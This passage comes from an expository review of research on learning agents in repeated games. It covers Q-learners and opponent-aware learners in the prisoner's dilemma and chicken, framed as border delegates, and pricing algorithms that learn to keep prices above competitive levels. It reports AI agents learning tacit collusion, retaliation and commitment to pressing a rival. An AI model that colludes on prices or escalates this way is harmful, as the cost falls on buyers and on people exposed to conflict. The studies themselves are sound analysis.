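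People held back more than the baseline learners in all twelve combinations of patience and reward, and the difference was significant in eight. *On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022), however, compared Q-learners with people across many laboratory versions of the game and found correlations above 0.8 between their cooperation rates. Q-learners are thus likely to cooperate more in games where people do, but human experiments would overstate how much restraint to expect from these algorithms.

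The average cooperation rate also doesn't show what the learners are doing. Win-stay, lose-shift, the rule from Luo and colleagues' example, is the strategy best suited to restraint among those in Kasberger and colleagues' simulations. When both sides use it and one presses by accident, both press in the next round and both hold back in the one after that. The two sides recover quickly from a false alarm, but the rule is a weak deterrent at the border. A deliberate press yields 4 and then 2 before peace returns, compared with 3 and 3 for holding back, so pressing has a slightly higher payoff at any δ below 1.

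Another common strategy, called win-shift-lose-shift, holds back only if both sides pressed in the last round. When both learners use it, they alternate forever between mutual restraint and mutual pressing, so the cooperation rate is 50%. At the border, quiet and violent hours would alternate. With the highest reward and δ of 0.9 or more, this was the most common strategy. It became so common that raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 lowered the cooperation rate.

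The cycle can start from two learners that press in every situation. As they go on pressing, each learner's estimate for pressing after mutual pressing may fall below its starting estimate for holding back. If this happens to both at about the same time, they hold back together and earn the reward for mutual restraint, so they continue to hold back after rounds of mutual pressing. But they still press after a round of mutual restraint.

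When Kasberger and colleagues rotated learners among partners in larger groups during training, the win-shift-lose-shift cycle disappeared. The main cooperative strategy became grim trigger, which answers a single offence with lasting retaliation. Grim trigger deters better, but a false alarm also sets off lasting retaliation.

Longer exploration had opposite effects in different games. In the baseline, random exploration alone brings a learner to each entry in its table about 20 times. When this was raised to 1,000, learners with δ = 0.95 and a reward of 40 or 48 cooperated slightly more than people did. But at δ = 0.9 and a reward of 40, the learners' cooperation rate fell from about 40% to about 20%, and 92% of learners with δ = 0.95 and a reward of 32 learned to always press. Longer exploration seems to help learners learn restraint where the payoffs strongly favour it and learn to press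 elsewhere.

*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) comes closest to the border game. Its payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 are the border payoffs minus 4, and its δ is 0.95. Its results also depended heavily on the exploration rate. The paper adds that an agent in this game may learn to cooperate only after "many lifetimes in prison".

The evidence on the learning rate is inconsistent. One study in Zheng and colleagues' review found high cooperation when learners had a low learning rate, meaning they kept most of their past experience, and also valued the future. But among Kasberger and colleagues' more patient, better-rewarded learners, the lowest learning rate produced constant pressing in about 70% of cases, against about 20% at higher rates. The study in the review used payoffs with little temptation to exploit and learners that never stopped exploring. Kasberger and colleagues' learners gradually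 stopped exploring, which may have left the slowest ones too little time to learn restraint.

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied pairs of Q-learners that keep learning, with one round of memory and a constant exploration rate. They showed that such pairs can spend most of their time playing cooperative strategies, and derived a boundary between the settings where this can happen and those where defection dominates. The boundary was a strong predictor in extensive simulations. Constant exploration therefore doesn't rule out restraint if the learners have memory and the payoffs are on the cooperative side of the boundary.

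### Chicken: one side presses and the other yields

In chicken, two ordinary learners tend to settle into different roles, with one pressing and the other holding back. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, simulated a version in which each side gets 30 if both hold back and −30 if both press. If only one presses, it gets 40 and the other gets 0. Each learner directly adjusts the probabilities of its actions to raise its expected payoff, without keeping a table of estimates. It can also predict the other's move before choosing, but must sometimes act without a prediction.

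One of these naive learners, as Hutter calls them, ended up always pressing and the other always yielding. Small differences in their random starting values determined which one pressed. Together they earned 40 a round, although mutual restraint would have given them 60.

With the border payoffs, a small difference between learners can grow. In chicken, pressing is better than yielding only if the rival presses less than one time in twelve. Suppose both sides start by pressing about half the time, side A slightly more often than side B. They collide in about a quarter of rounds, and both learn to press less. B faces the more aggressive rival, so it backs off faster and is the first to press less than one time in twelve. From then on, A does better by pressing and B by yielding.

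Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, found the same division of roles when the agents had to learn how to move as well as whether to give way. Two agents start at the edges of a 64-by-64 grid, and each must reach the opposite side. In one layout they face each other, and in another their paths cross at right angles. Each agent is a deep Q-learner, which uses a neural network in place of the table, and receives recent images of its own position, its target and the other agent's position.

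An agent earns a reward for reaching its target edge. It loses a large amount for colliding or leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small amount for every step. In both layouts, the agent that happened to find its target first learned to go straight there, while the other learned to step aside or wait.

This is the aggressor's equilibrium of chicken, but an agent loses much less by yielding on the grid than a state does at the border. Reddi and Vinnicombe rank the rewards but don't give their sizes. Going straight past an agent that gives way is best, giving way is second, and colliding is worst. An agent that gives way gets about the same whatever the other does, so the pair would gain nothing if both gave way. The asymmetric solution works like a right of way at a junction. At the border, the state that always yields gets 1 a round, but it would get 3 if both states showed restraint.

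When one side yields every time, there are no collisions, but the other side still presses in every round, so this is not restraint. The pattern may also be less stable between states than between programs. A learner that loses every confrontation keeps yielding as long as yielding earns more than colliding, but a government whose learner keeps losing can switch it off, change its reward or replace it with a rule that always presses. If the rival's delegate has already learned to press, that rule leads straight to collisions.

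### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

Naive learners treat the other side's current behaviour as given. Foerster and colleagues (2018) developed Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, so that a learner would take into account how its own behaviour changes what the other side learns. Let θ_A and θ_B be the numbers that determine the two sides' behaviour, such as their chances of holding back in each situation, and let V_A and V_B be their expected payoffs. A naive learner A adjusts θ_A to raise

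V_A(θ_A, θ_B).

A LOLA learner adjusts θ_A to raise

V_A(θ_A, θ_B + η · ∇_B V_B(θ_A, θ_B)).

The added term is the next learning step B would take if B were naive. The gradient ∇_B V_B gives the direction in which B can raise its payoff, and the look-ahead rate η sets how far A assumes B will move. Since B's step depends on θ_A, A's value under the formula is higher when its behaviour pushes B's learning in a direction that helps A.

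In a two-player bargaining game, one player divides $10 either equally or 8 to 2 in its own favour, and the other can reject the unequal offer, which leaves both with nothing. A naive responder learns to accept, because $2 is better than nothing. A LOLA responder with a large enough look-ahead rate can learn to reject, because the proposer does better by offering the equal split once the chance that the unequal offer is accepted falls below 5/8. In Hutter's simulations, the LOLA responder moved towards rejection in some regions of the game, while the naive responder never did.

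At the border, the same calculation makes retaliation worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma. A delegate that becomes more likely to press after the rival presses may lose some payoff now, but it gives the rival a reason to learn restraint. Hutter ran 100 pairs of LOLA learners through 1,000 learning steps at each look-ahead rate. At a very low rate, they behaved like naive learners and ended up pressing. When the rate was about three times the rival's actual learning step, mutual restraint was almost guaranteed. These learners played single rounds and could predict each other, but a repeated version with one round of memory gave similar results.

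Naive learners did not keep reciprocating even when Hutter started them close to reciprocity. Cooperation was high at first and began to decline after a few hundred learning steps. Against a rival that almost always reciprocates, holding back unconditionally earns slightly more than reciprocating, because it avoids chains of retaliation. Both learners therefore drifted towards unconditional restraint, which removed each one's reason to hold back. LOLA learners kept reciprocating, because their update accounts for the rival learning to exploit a softer policy.

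In chicken, the same foresight rewards a learner for appearing committed to pressing. If A presses more reliably, B learns to yield, so A's formula favours pressing. Hutter paired a LOLA learner with a look-ahead rate of 3 against one with a rate of 1, and they averaged 33.0 and 9.8 respectively. In the same pairing under Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), a successor to LOLA that limits how strongly a learner tries to influence its rival, the learner with the lower rate got 0. The winner under SOS moved towards pressing regardless of what it predicted, so it was in effect committed to pressing.

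Looking further ahead is not always an advantage. A LOLA learner with a rate of 10 got nothing against one with a rate of 1, probably because the rival's current direction of learning predicts its behavior poorly so many steps ahead. A rate of 3 did best against both higher and lower rates, so each principal would want to choose it. But when both chose it, they averaged about 21 each, hardly more than the 20 that two naive learners average. In the prisoner's dilemma, when both principals made this choice, each got nearly the full 30.

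The worst results came from simplified versions of LOLA and SOS, which approximate the effect of the rival's next step instead of calculating it exactly. With high look-ahead rates, two such learners in chicken ended up pressing against each other. Each would have gained by holding back, and a naive learner would have moved that way. But each learner's update was calculated as if the rival were about to give way, so the learner kept pressing.

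Hutter did find settings that led to restraint. Two exact LOLA learners were most likely to reach it at certain intermediate look-ahead rates, and repeated chicken with one round of memory produced more restraint than single rounds with prediction. In single rounds, two exact SOS learners did no better than naive learners at any look-ahead rate. So a state can't count on foresight alone to prevent a race to commit.

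Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, addressed a flaw in LOLA's formula, which treats the rival as a naive learner even when the rival also uses LOLA. Their method, Consistent LOLA (COLA), trains a pair of update rules so that each correctly accounts for the other. In chicken with high look-ahead rates, COLA and exact LOLA learners swerved, while simplified LOLA and SOS learners crashed. In the prisoner's dilemma, COLA learners earned close to the best joint payoff at a high look-ahead rate but learned to press at a low one.

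But consistency did not completely solve the problem. Willi and colleagues prove that learners that model each other correctly can still leave a stable outcome while trying to influence each other. COLA also requires the rival's payoffs, parameters and gradients, which a state could get only by inspecting or stealing the rival's delegate.

Later methods need less information about how the rival learns. According to Willi and colleagues, Model-Free Opponent Shaping, by Lu and colleagues (2022), makes no assumption about the rival's learning algorithm. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2025), Meulemans and colleagues trained agents that use a long record of play to infer how others are learning, and these agents came to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This brings opponent-aware learning closer to what a state could use, since a state can observe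 its rival's moves. In a crisis that resembles chicken, the same ability could also help a delegate work out how to make its rival yield.

### Larger worlds

Real delegates would have to carry out a long series of movements rather than choose between two options. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo et al., 2017) studies games in which cooperating or defecting is a pattern of behaviour over many steps. In one of them, two deep Q-learners collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the other from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward in itself, but the agents learned to fire more when apples were scarce. A defence ministry could likewise end up with an aggressive delegate without ever having rewarded aggression.

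Melting Pot, a test suite that DeepMind released in 2021, includes versions of chicken in which agents move around and collect tokens for playing "hawk" (press) or "dove" (hold back). When two agents interact, they receive payoffs from a chicken payoff table based on the tokens they have collected. The test scenarios mix trained agents with unfamiliar players, including some that always play hawk, some that always play dove and some that retaliate against aggression. An agent that has learned only one role can do well against its training partner but badly in these scenarios, because it has to yield to some opponents and avoid provoking others.

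The outcomes for two learners in the simple games, and in Reddi and Vinnicombe's grid, were as follows.

| Game | What each side can use | Type of learner | Outcome | Restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | No memory | Q-learner, ε-greedy exploration that fades (Dolgopolov) | Both press in the long run | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | No memory | Q-learner, logit exploration that fades (Dolgopolov) | Both hold back if learning is fast and mutual pressing pays little more than being exploited; otherwise both press | Sometimes, but not with the border payoffs |
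| Prisoner's dilemma | One round of memory | Q-learner, exploration that fades (Kasberger and colleagues) | Pressing when patience or reward is low; otherwise a mix of reciprocity, cycles and constant pressing | Sometimes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | One round of memory | Q-learner, constant exploration (Meylahn and Schäfer) | Cooperative strategies dominate in some settings | Sometimes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Prediction of the rival's move | Naive learner (Hutter) | Both press | No |
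| Prisoner's dilemma | Prediction, or one round of memory | LOLA, medium look-ahead (Hutter) | Both usually hold back | Yes |
| Chicken | Prediction of the rival's move | Naive learner (Hutter) | One always presses, the other always yields | No, though collisions stop |
| Crossing a grid | Recent images | Deep Q-learner (Reddi and Vinnicombe) | One goes straight, the other gives way | No, though collisions stop |
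| Chicken | Prediction of the rival's move | Exact LOLA (Hutter) | Mutual restraint most likely at some medium look-ahead rates; otherwise mostly one side presses | Sometimes |
| Chicken | Prediction of the rival's move | Simplified LOLA or SOS, high look-ahead (Hutter) | Both press | No, the worst outcome for both |

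## Simulations of pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Economists have studied learned cooperation most closely in software that sets prices. Two firms selling similar products face a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both charge a high price, but each can earn more still by undercutting the other. Antitrust law typically targets explicit agreements to keep prices up. It rarely covers tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating. Regulators therefore want to know whether pricing software can learn tacit collusion on its own.

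In an early simulation by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), Q-learners produced less than competing firms should, which raised prices. But they cut output even further when they had no memory and ignored the future, and such learners cannot deter each other. The high prices might only have meant that the algorithms had learned badly. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) therefore examined the strategies behind the prices as well as the prices.

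### The market and the two learners

In each period of the simulation, two firms set prices at the same time, and buyers choose one of the two products or neither. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

and earns (p₁ − c) · q₁, where c is the cost of one unit. The quality of the products is a, the appeal of buying nothing is a₀, and a smaller μ means that buyers switch more readily to the cheaper product. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt this market with a = 2, c = 1, μ = 0.25 and a₀ = 0.

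With these values, the competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of a single period) is about 1.47, and each firm earns 0.223. The monopoly price, which maximises the firms' joint profit, is about 1.93, and each firm earns 0.337. If both firms are charging the monopoly price and one cuts its price to 1.66, it earns 0.412 and the other earns 0.200. The threat of a permanent return to competitive prices would deter this cut if δ is at least about 0.4, by the same calculation as for the border game.

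The learners choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97 and remember only the two prices from the previous round. Each learner's table therefore covers 15 × 15 = 225 situations and has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. In the main experiment, the learning rate is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. Each entry starts at the discounted profit that its price would earn against a rival choosing at random.

Learners explore less over time. In period t, a learner picks a random price with probability e^(−βt), where β is 0.000004. This probability starts at 100% and falls to 67% after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million. Random exploration alone updates each entry about 20 times.

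Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. A session ended when neither learner's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods, which happened in nearly all sessions. This took about 400,000 periods when the learners explored little and several million when they explored a lot.

The learners almost always ended up charging more than the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues measure the effect on profit by the profit gain, which is 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the monopoly profit. The gain ranged from 70% to 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. It averaged 85% in the main experiment, which is a profit of about 0.32 per firm per period.

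Prices were further from the monopoly level than this figure suggests, because profit changes little near its peak. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's replication, the average price was 0.67 on the collusion index, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. That is a price of about 1.78, at which a firm already earns about 86% of the extra profit available.

The learners reached these profits in different ways. In 28% of sessions both charged the same constant price, and in 37% they charged two different constant prices. In the rest, prices moved in a cycle, usually of two periods. In about half of all sessions each learner played a best response to the other, and on average a learner could have gained only 0.2% by switching to a best response. These results cover only the situations the learners actually reached, and their behaviour was very rarely optimal in all 225 situations.

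### What happened after a forced price cut

Once a session had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most if the rival did not react. The rival kept following its learned strategy, and the first firm returned to its own learned strategy in the next period.

Suppose both firms have settled on a price of 1.78, a common outcome, and each earns about 0.323. If one firm cuts its price to about 1.60, its profit rises to 0.355. In the next period the rival cuts its own price by about 13%, to 1.54. The first firm, now free to choose again, charges slightly more than 1.54 on average. If both charged 1.54, each would earn about 0.250, so the first firm gains 0.032 in one period and loses about 0.07 in the next. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods of the cut.

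The response made the price cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Calvano and colleagues interpret it as a reward-punishment scheme, in which firms keep prices high because cutting them would be unprofitable. By their definition, high prices without such a scheme are not collusion.

The behaviour of the firm that made the cut supports this reading. In an earlier draft, Calvano and colleagues point out that the rival's price is still high in the period of the cut. A firm that responded only to its rival's price would therefore return to its old price in the next period, and would lower it only after the rival retaliated. But the learner keeps its price low in that period, which makes sense if it has learned that retaliation follows its own price cuts.

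When the forced cut was small, both firms cut their prices further in the next period. This is also an argument against mechanical drift, because a system drifting back to its resting point after a disturbance would not be expected to move further away first. Across different learning and exploration settings, the size of the rival's response had a correlation of 0.76 with the profit gain.

The learners never adopted grim trigger, the strategy used to calculate the 0.4 threshold. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because under grim trigger a single low price tried by chance would have ended cooperation long before training was over.

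In 92% of sessions, prices also returned to their long-run level from all 225 possible pairs of starting prices. The learned pattern is therefore stable, but this raises the question of whether the algorithms respond to cheating in particular. Later researchers tested this by forcing other changes and by giving trained algorithms new partners.

### Patience, memory and the shape of the market

Calvano and colleagues changed one feature of the main experiment at a time:

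| Change to the main experiment | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One firm's unit cost is half the other's | 76% |
| Large random swings in demand | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves the market at random | Below 60% |
| Discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95 | 16% |

The last result is close to competition, because the exact competitive price is not on the grid and the profit gain is already about 12% if both firms charge the nearest available price above it. When δ falls below 0.35, the gain rises slightly again, although less patient firms should have less reason to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of the updating formula. A lower δ gives the latest profit more weight relative to what the table already contains, so earlier results lose influence faster.

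Firms that reprice every few minutes should have a δ much closer to 1 than 0.95 is. That favours collusion in theory, but in the earlier draft Q-learning worked less well at such values. Sessions settled less often and profit gains were smaller, probably because one period's profit becomes tiny compared with the accumulated value in the table.

Without memory, the learners earned little more than the 12% that the grid alone can produce. But in the draft, which used different market values, remembering two periods instead of one lowered the profit gain from 80% to 76%. A two-period memory enlarges the table from 3,375 entries to about 760,000, and the learners did no extra exploration to fill it.

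Results for more firms have the same problem, because four firms with a one-period memory also need tables of that size. When Calvano and colleagues let three firms explore more, the profit gain rose from 64% to about 75%. Part of the fall in profit gain from two firms to three therefore came from poorer learning, so a simulation with a fixed amount of exploration will overstate how much extra competitors protect buyers.

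Random entry and exit reduced cooperation more than any other change that left the firms patient. Fewer than 10% of those sessions ended in an equilibrium. Rivals responded mildly to a price cut, and cheating was profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

### Taking turns to set prices

Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, studied firms that take turns setting prices, reasoning that two programs are unlikely to change prices at exactly the same moment. Each price in his simulation lasts two periods, during which the rival can respond once. The products are identical, production costs nothing, and the cheaper firm serves the whole market. At a price p, buyers purchase 1 − p units in total, and firms that charge the same price split the sales equally.

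If both firms charge 0.5, they maximize their joint profit and each earns 0.125 a period. Klein's competitive benchmark is a price war in which the firms undercut each other step by step until one returns to a high price and the undercutting starts again. With prices in steps of one-sixth, each firm earns about 0.061 a period on average in this price war.

When only a few prices were available, the learners often settled on a constant high price, and Klein found that they supported it by retaliating after a forced price cut. With more prices to choose from, they increasingly undercut each other and then suddenly raised prices, in cycles similar to those often seen in fuel markets. These cycles were generally not an equilibrium, so at least one firm could have earned more by changing its strategy, but average prices still exceeded the competitive benchmark.

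Klein's learners set prices in turn and react only to the rival's current price, whereas those of Calvano and colleagues move simultaneously and also use their own previous price. Learners can therefore keep prices high without moving simultaneously or remembering their own moves. But Calvano and colleagues object that taking turns may itself make cooperation easier, because neither firm can change its price while the other responds. They cite an experiment in which people also cooperated readily when they took turns.

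### The time it takes to learn

Learned collusion, even if genuine, takes a long time to appear. With a learning rate of 0.125 and exploration that fades somewhat faster than in the main experiment, sessions took 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Profits begin to rise well before the end, but at that stage the firms are still charging many prices at random.

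*Artificial Collusion* sharpens this objection by finding that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to what the firm is trying to maximise. With a δ of 0.95, a profit 100 periods away counts for less than 1% of the same profit today. A firm that valued its profits this way would not experiment for hundreds of thousands of periods to raise later profits.

Firms could train their software in a simulator instead. Calvano and colleagues note that this would help less with pricing than with a game like chess, because two firms have to arrive at compatible behaviour. When the researchers paired trained learners with new rivals, much of the profit gain disappeared at first, though it recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

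Faster algorithms weaken the objection. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used learners that can charge any price and adjust their pricing policy directly instead of filling in a table. In the same kind of market, they could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six months if each period lasts five minutes. In 36% of simulations, learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the rest, a firm could typically raise its profit by only a few hundredths of a percent by cheating, so it had little incentive to leave the high price even without a punishment.

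### High prices without a threat

Several economists have argued that Q-learners can keep prices high without deterring anyone from undercutting, because the learners fail to discover that it would be profitable.

This can happen in a market with just two prices. The high price is the monopoly price, the low price is the competitive one, and profits are those from the market above multiplied by 100. Each firm earns 34 if both charge the high price and 22 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 37 and the other earns 12. Both firms use Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.15, but they have no memory and give future profits no weight. Their profit estimates for both prices start at zero. Each firm picks its first price at random and afterward charges whichever price has the higher estimate.

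If both firms happen to start with the high price, each earns 34, and its estimate for the high price rises from 0 to 5.1. Its estimate for the low price stays at 0 because it has not charged that price. Both firms therefore charge the high price again, and the estimate climbs towards 34. Neither finds out that undercutting would earn 37. The firms have no memory, so no threat is keeping the price high.

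The same process can produce other outcomes. If both firms start with the low price, they stay there and earn 22 each. If they start with different prices, the firm with the high price keeps earning 12, although switching to the low price would earn it 22. It doesn't switch because its estimate for the high price is small but positive, while its estimate for the low price is still zero.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes changed the algorithm to use synchronous updating, in which a Q-learner also updates its estimates for the prices it did not charge, using what each would have earned against the rival's actual price. In the example, if both firms start at the high price, each raises its estimate to 5.1 for the high price and 5.55 for the low price, so both switch to the low price. In that period the low price earns 22 and the high price would have earned 12. The estimates become about 8.0 for the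 low price and 6.1 for the high price, and prices stay low. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso summarise the result as showing that synchronous updating drives prices to the competitive level when the learners care only about the present. Updating this way requires more information, because a firm has to know how much it would have sold at prices it did not charge.

A learner that updates only its estimate for the price it charged can still discover the benefit of undercutting if it explores enough, as memoryless learners do in the prisoner's dilemma. Once its estimate for the high price has reached 34, the firm must try the low price sixteen times against a high-priced rival before its estimate for the low price becomes the larger of the two. If it stops exploring after ten tries, it keeps charging the high price.

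Abada and Lambin reached a similar conclusion using a simulated energy market, where the learners bought, stored and sold energy. *Learning to Charge More* reports that they attribute the seemingly collusive prices to imperfect exploration. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) reports that Q-learners that explored enough did not collude in later simulations by Abada and colleagues.

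The correlated errors behind Banchio and Mantegazza's cooperative cycles can also keep prices high. If both learners have come to undervalue the low price, they may raise their prices at about the same time. The high price then does well for each, but only because the other has raised its price too. A learner can detect this only by testing a price while the other's price stays the same, which seldom happens when both explore little.

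Correlated experiments can mislead other algorithms too. Hansen, Misra and Pai simulated firms that set prices with Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), which tries the price whose profit could plausibly be highest given the evidence so far. Because UCB makes no random choices, two copies get similar evidence and try similar prices together when demand contains little noise, so neither learns what happens when it undercuts alone.

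Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues accept that some high prices arise this way. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, they call these prices spurious and reserve "genuine" for prices that a reward-punishment scheme supports. They argue that the learners in Asker, Fershtman and Pakes's study explored mechanically, while their own explored at random. A learner explores mechanically when its starting estimates are set very high. Each price it tries earns less than estimated, so it moves on to the next one without any random choices.

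In their 2020 experiments, learners that explored only in this mechanical way colluded almost perfectly. A very high profit is therefore poor evidence of a punishment scheme, because it can result from the kind of exploration they associate with spurious results.

The best evidence for their reading is that high prices largely disappeared when the learners had a low δ, which made them less patient, or no memory. But both changes do more than remove the threat. A lower δ also speeds up forgetting, and removing memory shrinks the table from 3,375 entries to 15. The same amount of exploration then tests each price far more often, which would also help a learner discover that undercutting is profitable.

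### Conditions for locking in high prices

*Learning to Charge More*, first posted in 2025, gives mathematical conditions under which Q-learning firms keep charging high prices once exploration ends. The conditions apply to any number of firms with a one-period memory. They compare the profit from the high price with each firm's estimates for its alternatives.

The two-price market shows why these estimates matter. Suppose exploration has ended and both firms have just charged the high price. If they keep doing so, each firm updates the same entry in every period:

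Q ← 0.85 · Q + 0.15 · (34 + δQ).

This moves Q steadily towards 34/(1 − δ), which is 680 when δ is 0.95. If the estimate for the low price in that situation is below both the current Q and 680, the firm never switches. This holds even if the estimate is wrong, because the firm no longer tests it.

The paper proves that firms can reach such a state with positive probability, starting from a random table or one filled with zeros. For the table of zeros, it calculates a lower bound on the probability from one possible history, in which every firm happens to charge the high price throughout the exploration period. The same proof applies to the competitive price. Which price persists depends on what the firms happened to try, as in the example without memory.

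Firms that have locked in a high price may have learned different strategies. Some charge that price whatever the rival does, which the paper calls naive collusion. This is generally not an equilibrium, because the rival could undercut without being punished. Others have learned grim trigger or a strategy that raises prices step by step, both of which include punishment. Market prices would look the same in each case until a firm undercut.

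*Learning to Charge More* reports that Bertrand and colleagues (2025) proved that, in the prisoner's dilemma, Q-learning with a one-period memory can learn win-stay, lose-shift instead of permanent defection. Their proof requires optimistic starting estimates and a single table that both players share. Two separate firms would not share a table, but two copies of the same program with the same settings could come close to sharing one.

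### Algorithms that reach competitive prices

Bichler and colleagues studied bandit algorithms, which track how much each price has earned and need no information about rivals. They argue that these algorithms are more realistic than Q-learning with memory of past prices, because they adapt faster and a firm can run them for many products.

Their main result is a proof that mean-based algorithms converge to the competitive price, or a price next to it, in several standard markets, including one with the demand formula above. Mean-based algorithms here favour the price with the best record so far.

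The proof relies on firms ruling out high prices one after another. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, a firm earns the most by charging about 1.68 even when its rival charges 1.97, the highest price on the grid. No price above 1.68 is ever a best response, so mean-based learners eventually abandon all of them. Once both firms have done so, the best response is at most about 1.56, and then at most about 1.51. The limit keeps falling until it reaches the competitive price of 1.47. These learners have no memory of past prices, so the prospect of retaliation cannot stop the process.

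*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) also uses this market and, as its title says, rules out collusion for another class of learners.

Bichler and colleagues also simulated algorithms that their proof does not cover. Most still reached competitive prices. Prices stayed above the competitive level only in markets with few sellers, when all of them used the same version of UCB or all used Q-learning. With UCB, this effect was much weaker with more than three sellers. When the sellers used different algorithms, prices fell quickly to the competitive level, even if one of the algorithms was UCB.

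Smaller differences between firms may not be enough to prevent high prices. In their draft, Calvano and colleagues gave two Q-learners different learning rates, and the profit gain stayed between 75% and 80%. When one learner explored for half as long as the other, the gain was still 78%. These learners colluded despite using different settings of the same method, whereas collusion did not last in Bichler and colleagues' simulations when firms used different methods. How often pricing software would collude in practice depends heavily on whether competing firms buy similar software, and firms seldom disclose which algorithms they use.

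## Tests of whether learned retaliation deters

After a forced price cut, trained pricing agents lower their own prices for a few periods and then return to the old level. Calvano and colleagues interpret this as a punishment that keeps each firm from undercutting the other. Later researchers tested this interpretation, mostly by turning off learning in trained agents and putting them in situations the original experiment left out.

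### What a deterrent has to do

A deterrent must respond to departures from some path of play, such as both firms charging the high price, and must make any such departure unprofitable. In game theory it must also be credible, meaning that the punisher has no better option when the time comes to punish.

Win-stay, lose-shift does all this in the two-price market. Each firm there earns 34 if both charge the high price and 22 if both charge the low one. If only one firm undercuts, it earns 37 and its rival earns 12. When both firms play win-stay, lose-shift and one cuts its price, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high price. The firm that cut its price gains 3 at once and loses 12 a period later, so cutting does not pay if the discount factor δ is above about one quarter.

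In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel used this market to measure how often Q-learners reach such a result. With two prices and a one-period memory, each firm has 16 possible strategies, so they could check all 256 pairs. With a δ of 0.95 and little exploration, only three pairs are equilibria: both firms always charge the low price, both play grim trigger, or both play win-stay, lose-shift. Of 1,000 simulated runs, 41% ended with both firms playing win-stay, lose-shift; 2.4% with both playing grim trigger; and 3.6% with both always charging the low price. The other 53% or so ended in pairs that were not equilibria, so at least one firm could have done better by changing its strategy.

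Some learners therefore acquire a real deterrent, at least in a very small market. But they have little time to learn it. While both firms explore heavily, neither punishing strategy is an equilibrium, and win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only when the exploration rate falls below about 29%. By then the firms seldom both try the high price in the same period, and they must do so several times to learn its value.

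The same paper points out that prices can also drop and recover when the firms' strategies don't form a collusive equilibrium. For example, suppose one firm plays tit for tat and the other always charges the high price. If the second firm cuts its price once, the first cuts in the next period, and then both return to the high price. The second firm earns 37 and then 12 instead of 34 in both periods, so it appears to face an effective threat. But nothing deters the tit-for-tat firm from undercutting the other in every period and earning 37 each time.

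With 15 prices, there are too many possible strategy pairs to check them all (the number has 530 digits). Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the market of Calvano and colleagues, froze their strategies, and examined each pair separately.

### Price cuts and price increases

They first repeated the original test and got the same result. When they forced one firm to cut its price for one period, the rival lowered its own price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. Prices returned to their earlier pattern in 98% of pairs, after 4.7 periods on average. The firm that made the cut gained 0.035 in the first period and then lost profits with a discounted value of 0.208. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92%.

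They then forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period. The rival gains customers, so if both firms had been charging 1.78, its profit rises from 0.323 to about 0.40 in that period. But in 960 pairs the rival responded by cutting its price, to about 1.51 on average, much as it did after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already observed that price increases set off price wars. They also found that the algorithms may settle on outcomes that are worse for both firms than competition, and then punish departures from them.

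Calvano and colleagues reply that punishing price increases is compatible with genuine collusion, since grim trigger also punishes them. They concede that it is puzzling for algorithms to learn this by trial and error. Their reply is logically sound, because a firm that retaliates against every price change still retaliates against price cuts. But it is an odd deterrent, and at the border a delegate that retaliates against any change might answer an unexpected withdrawal with an attack.

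Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have a simpler explanation for why prices return. Once both tables are frozen and exploration has stopped, the last two prices determine the next two. There are only 225 possible pairs of prices, so any sequence must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents, all 225 starting points led to the same final price or cycle. Prices in such a market return to where they were, whatever caused the disturbance.

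Even when the researchers filled the tables with random numbers instead of training the algorithms, prices returned exactly to their earlier level in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs. Training also made the return faster, at about 5 periods instead of 14, and more likely to end at a high price.

So the return to high prices is weak evidence of punishment, but it isn't evidence against it. Two firms that play win-stay, lose-shift in the two-price market also return to the high price from every starting point, and their response deters departures from it. Showing that a response fails to deter requires showing that some departure from the high price would be profitable.

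### Departures that plan ahead

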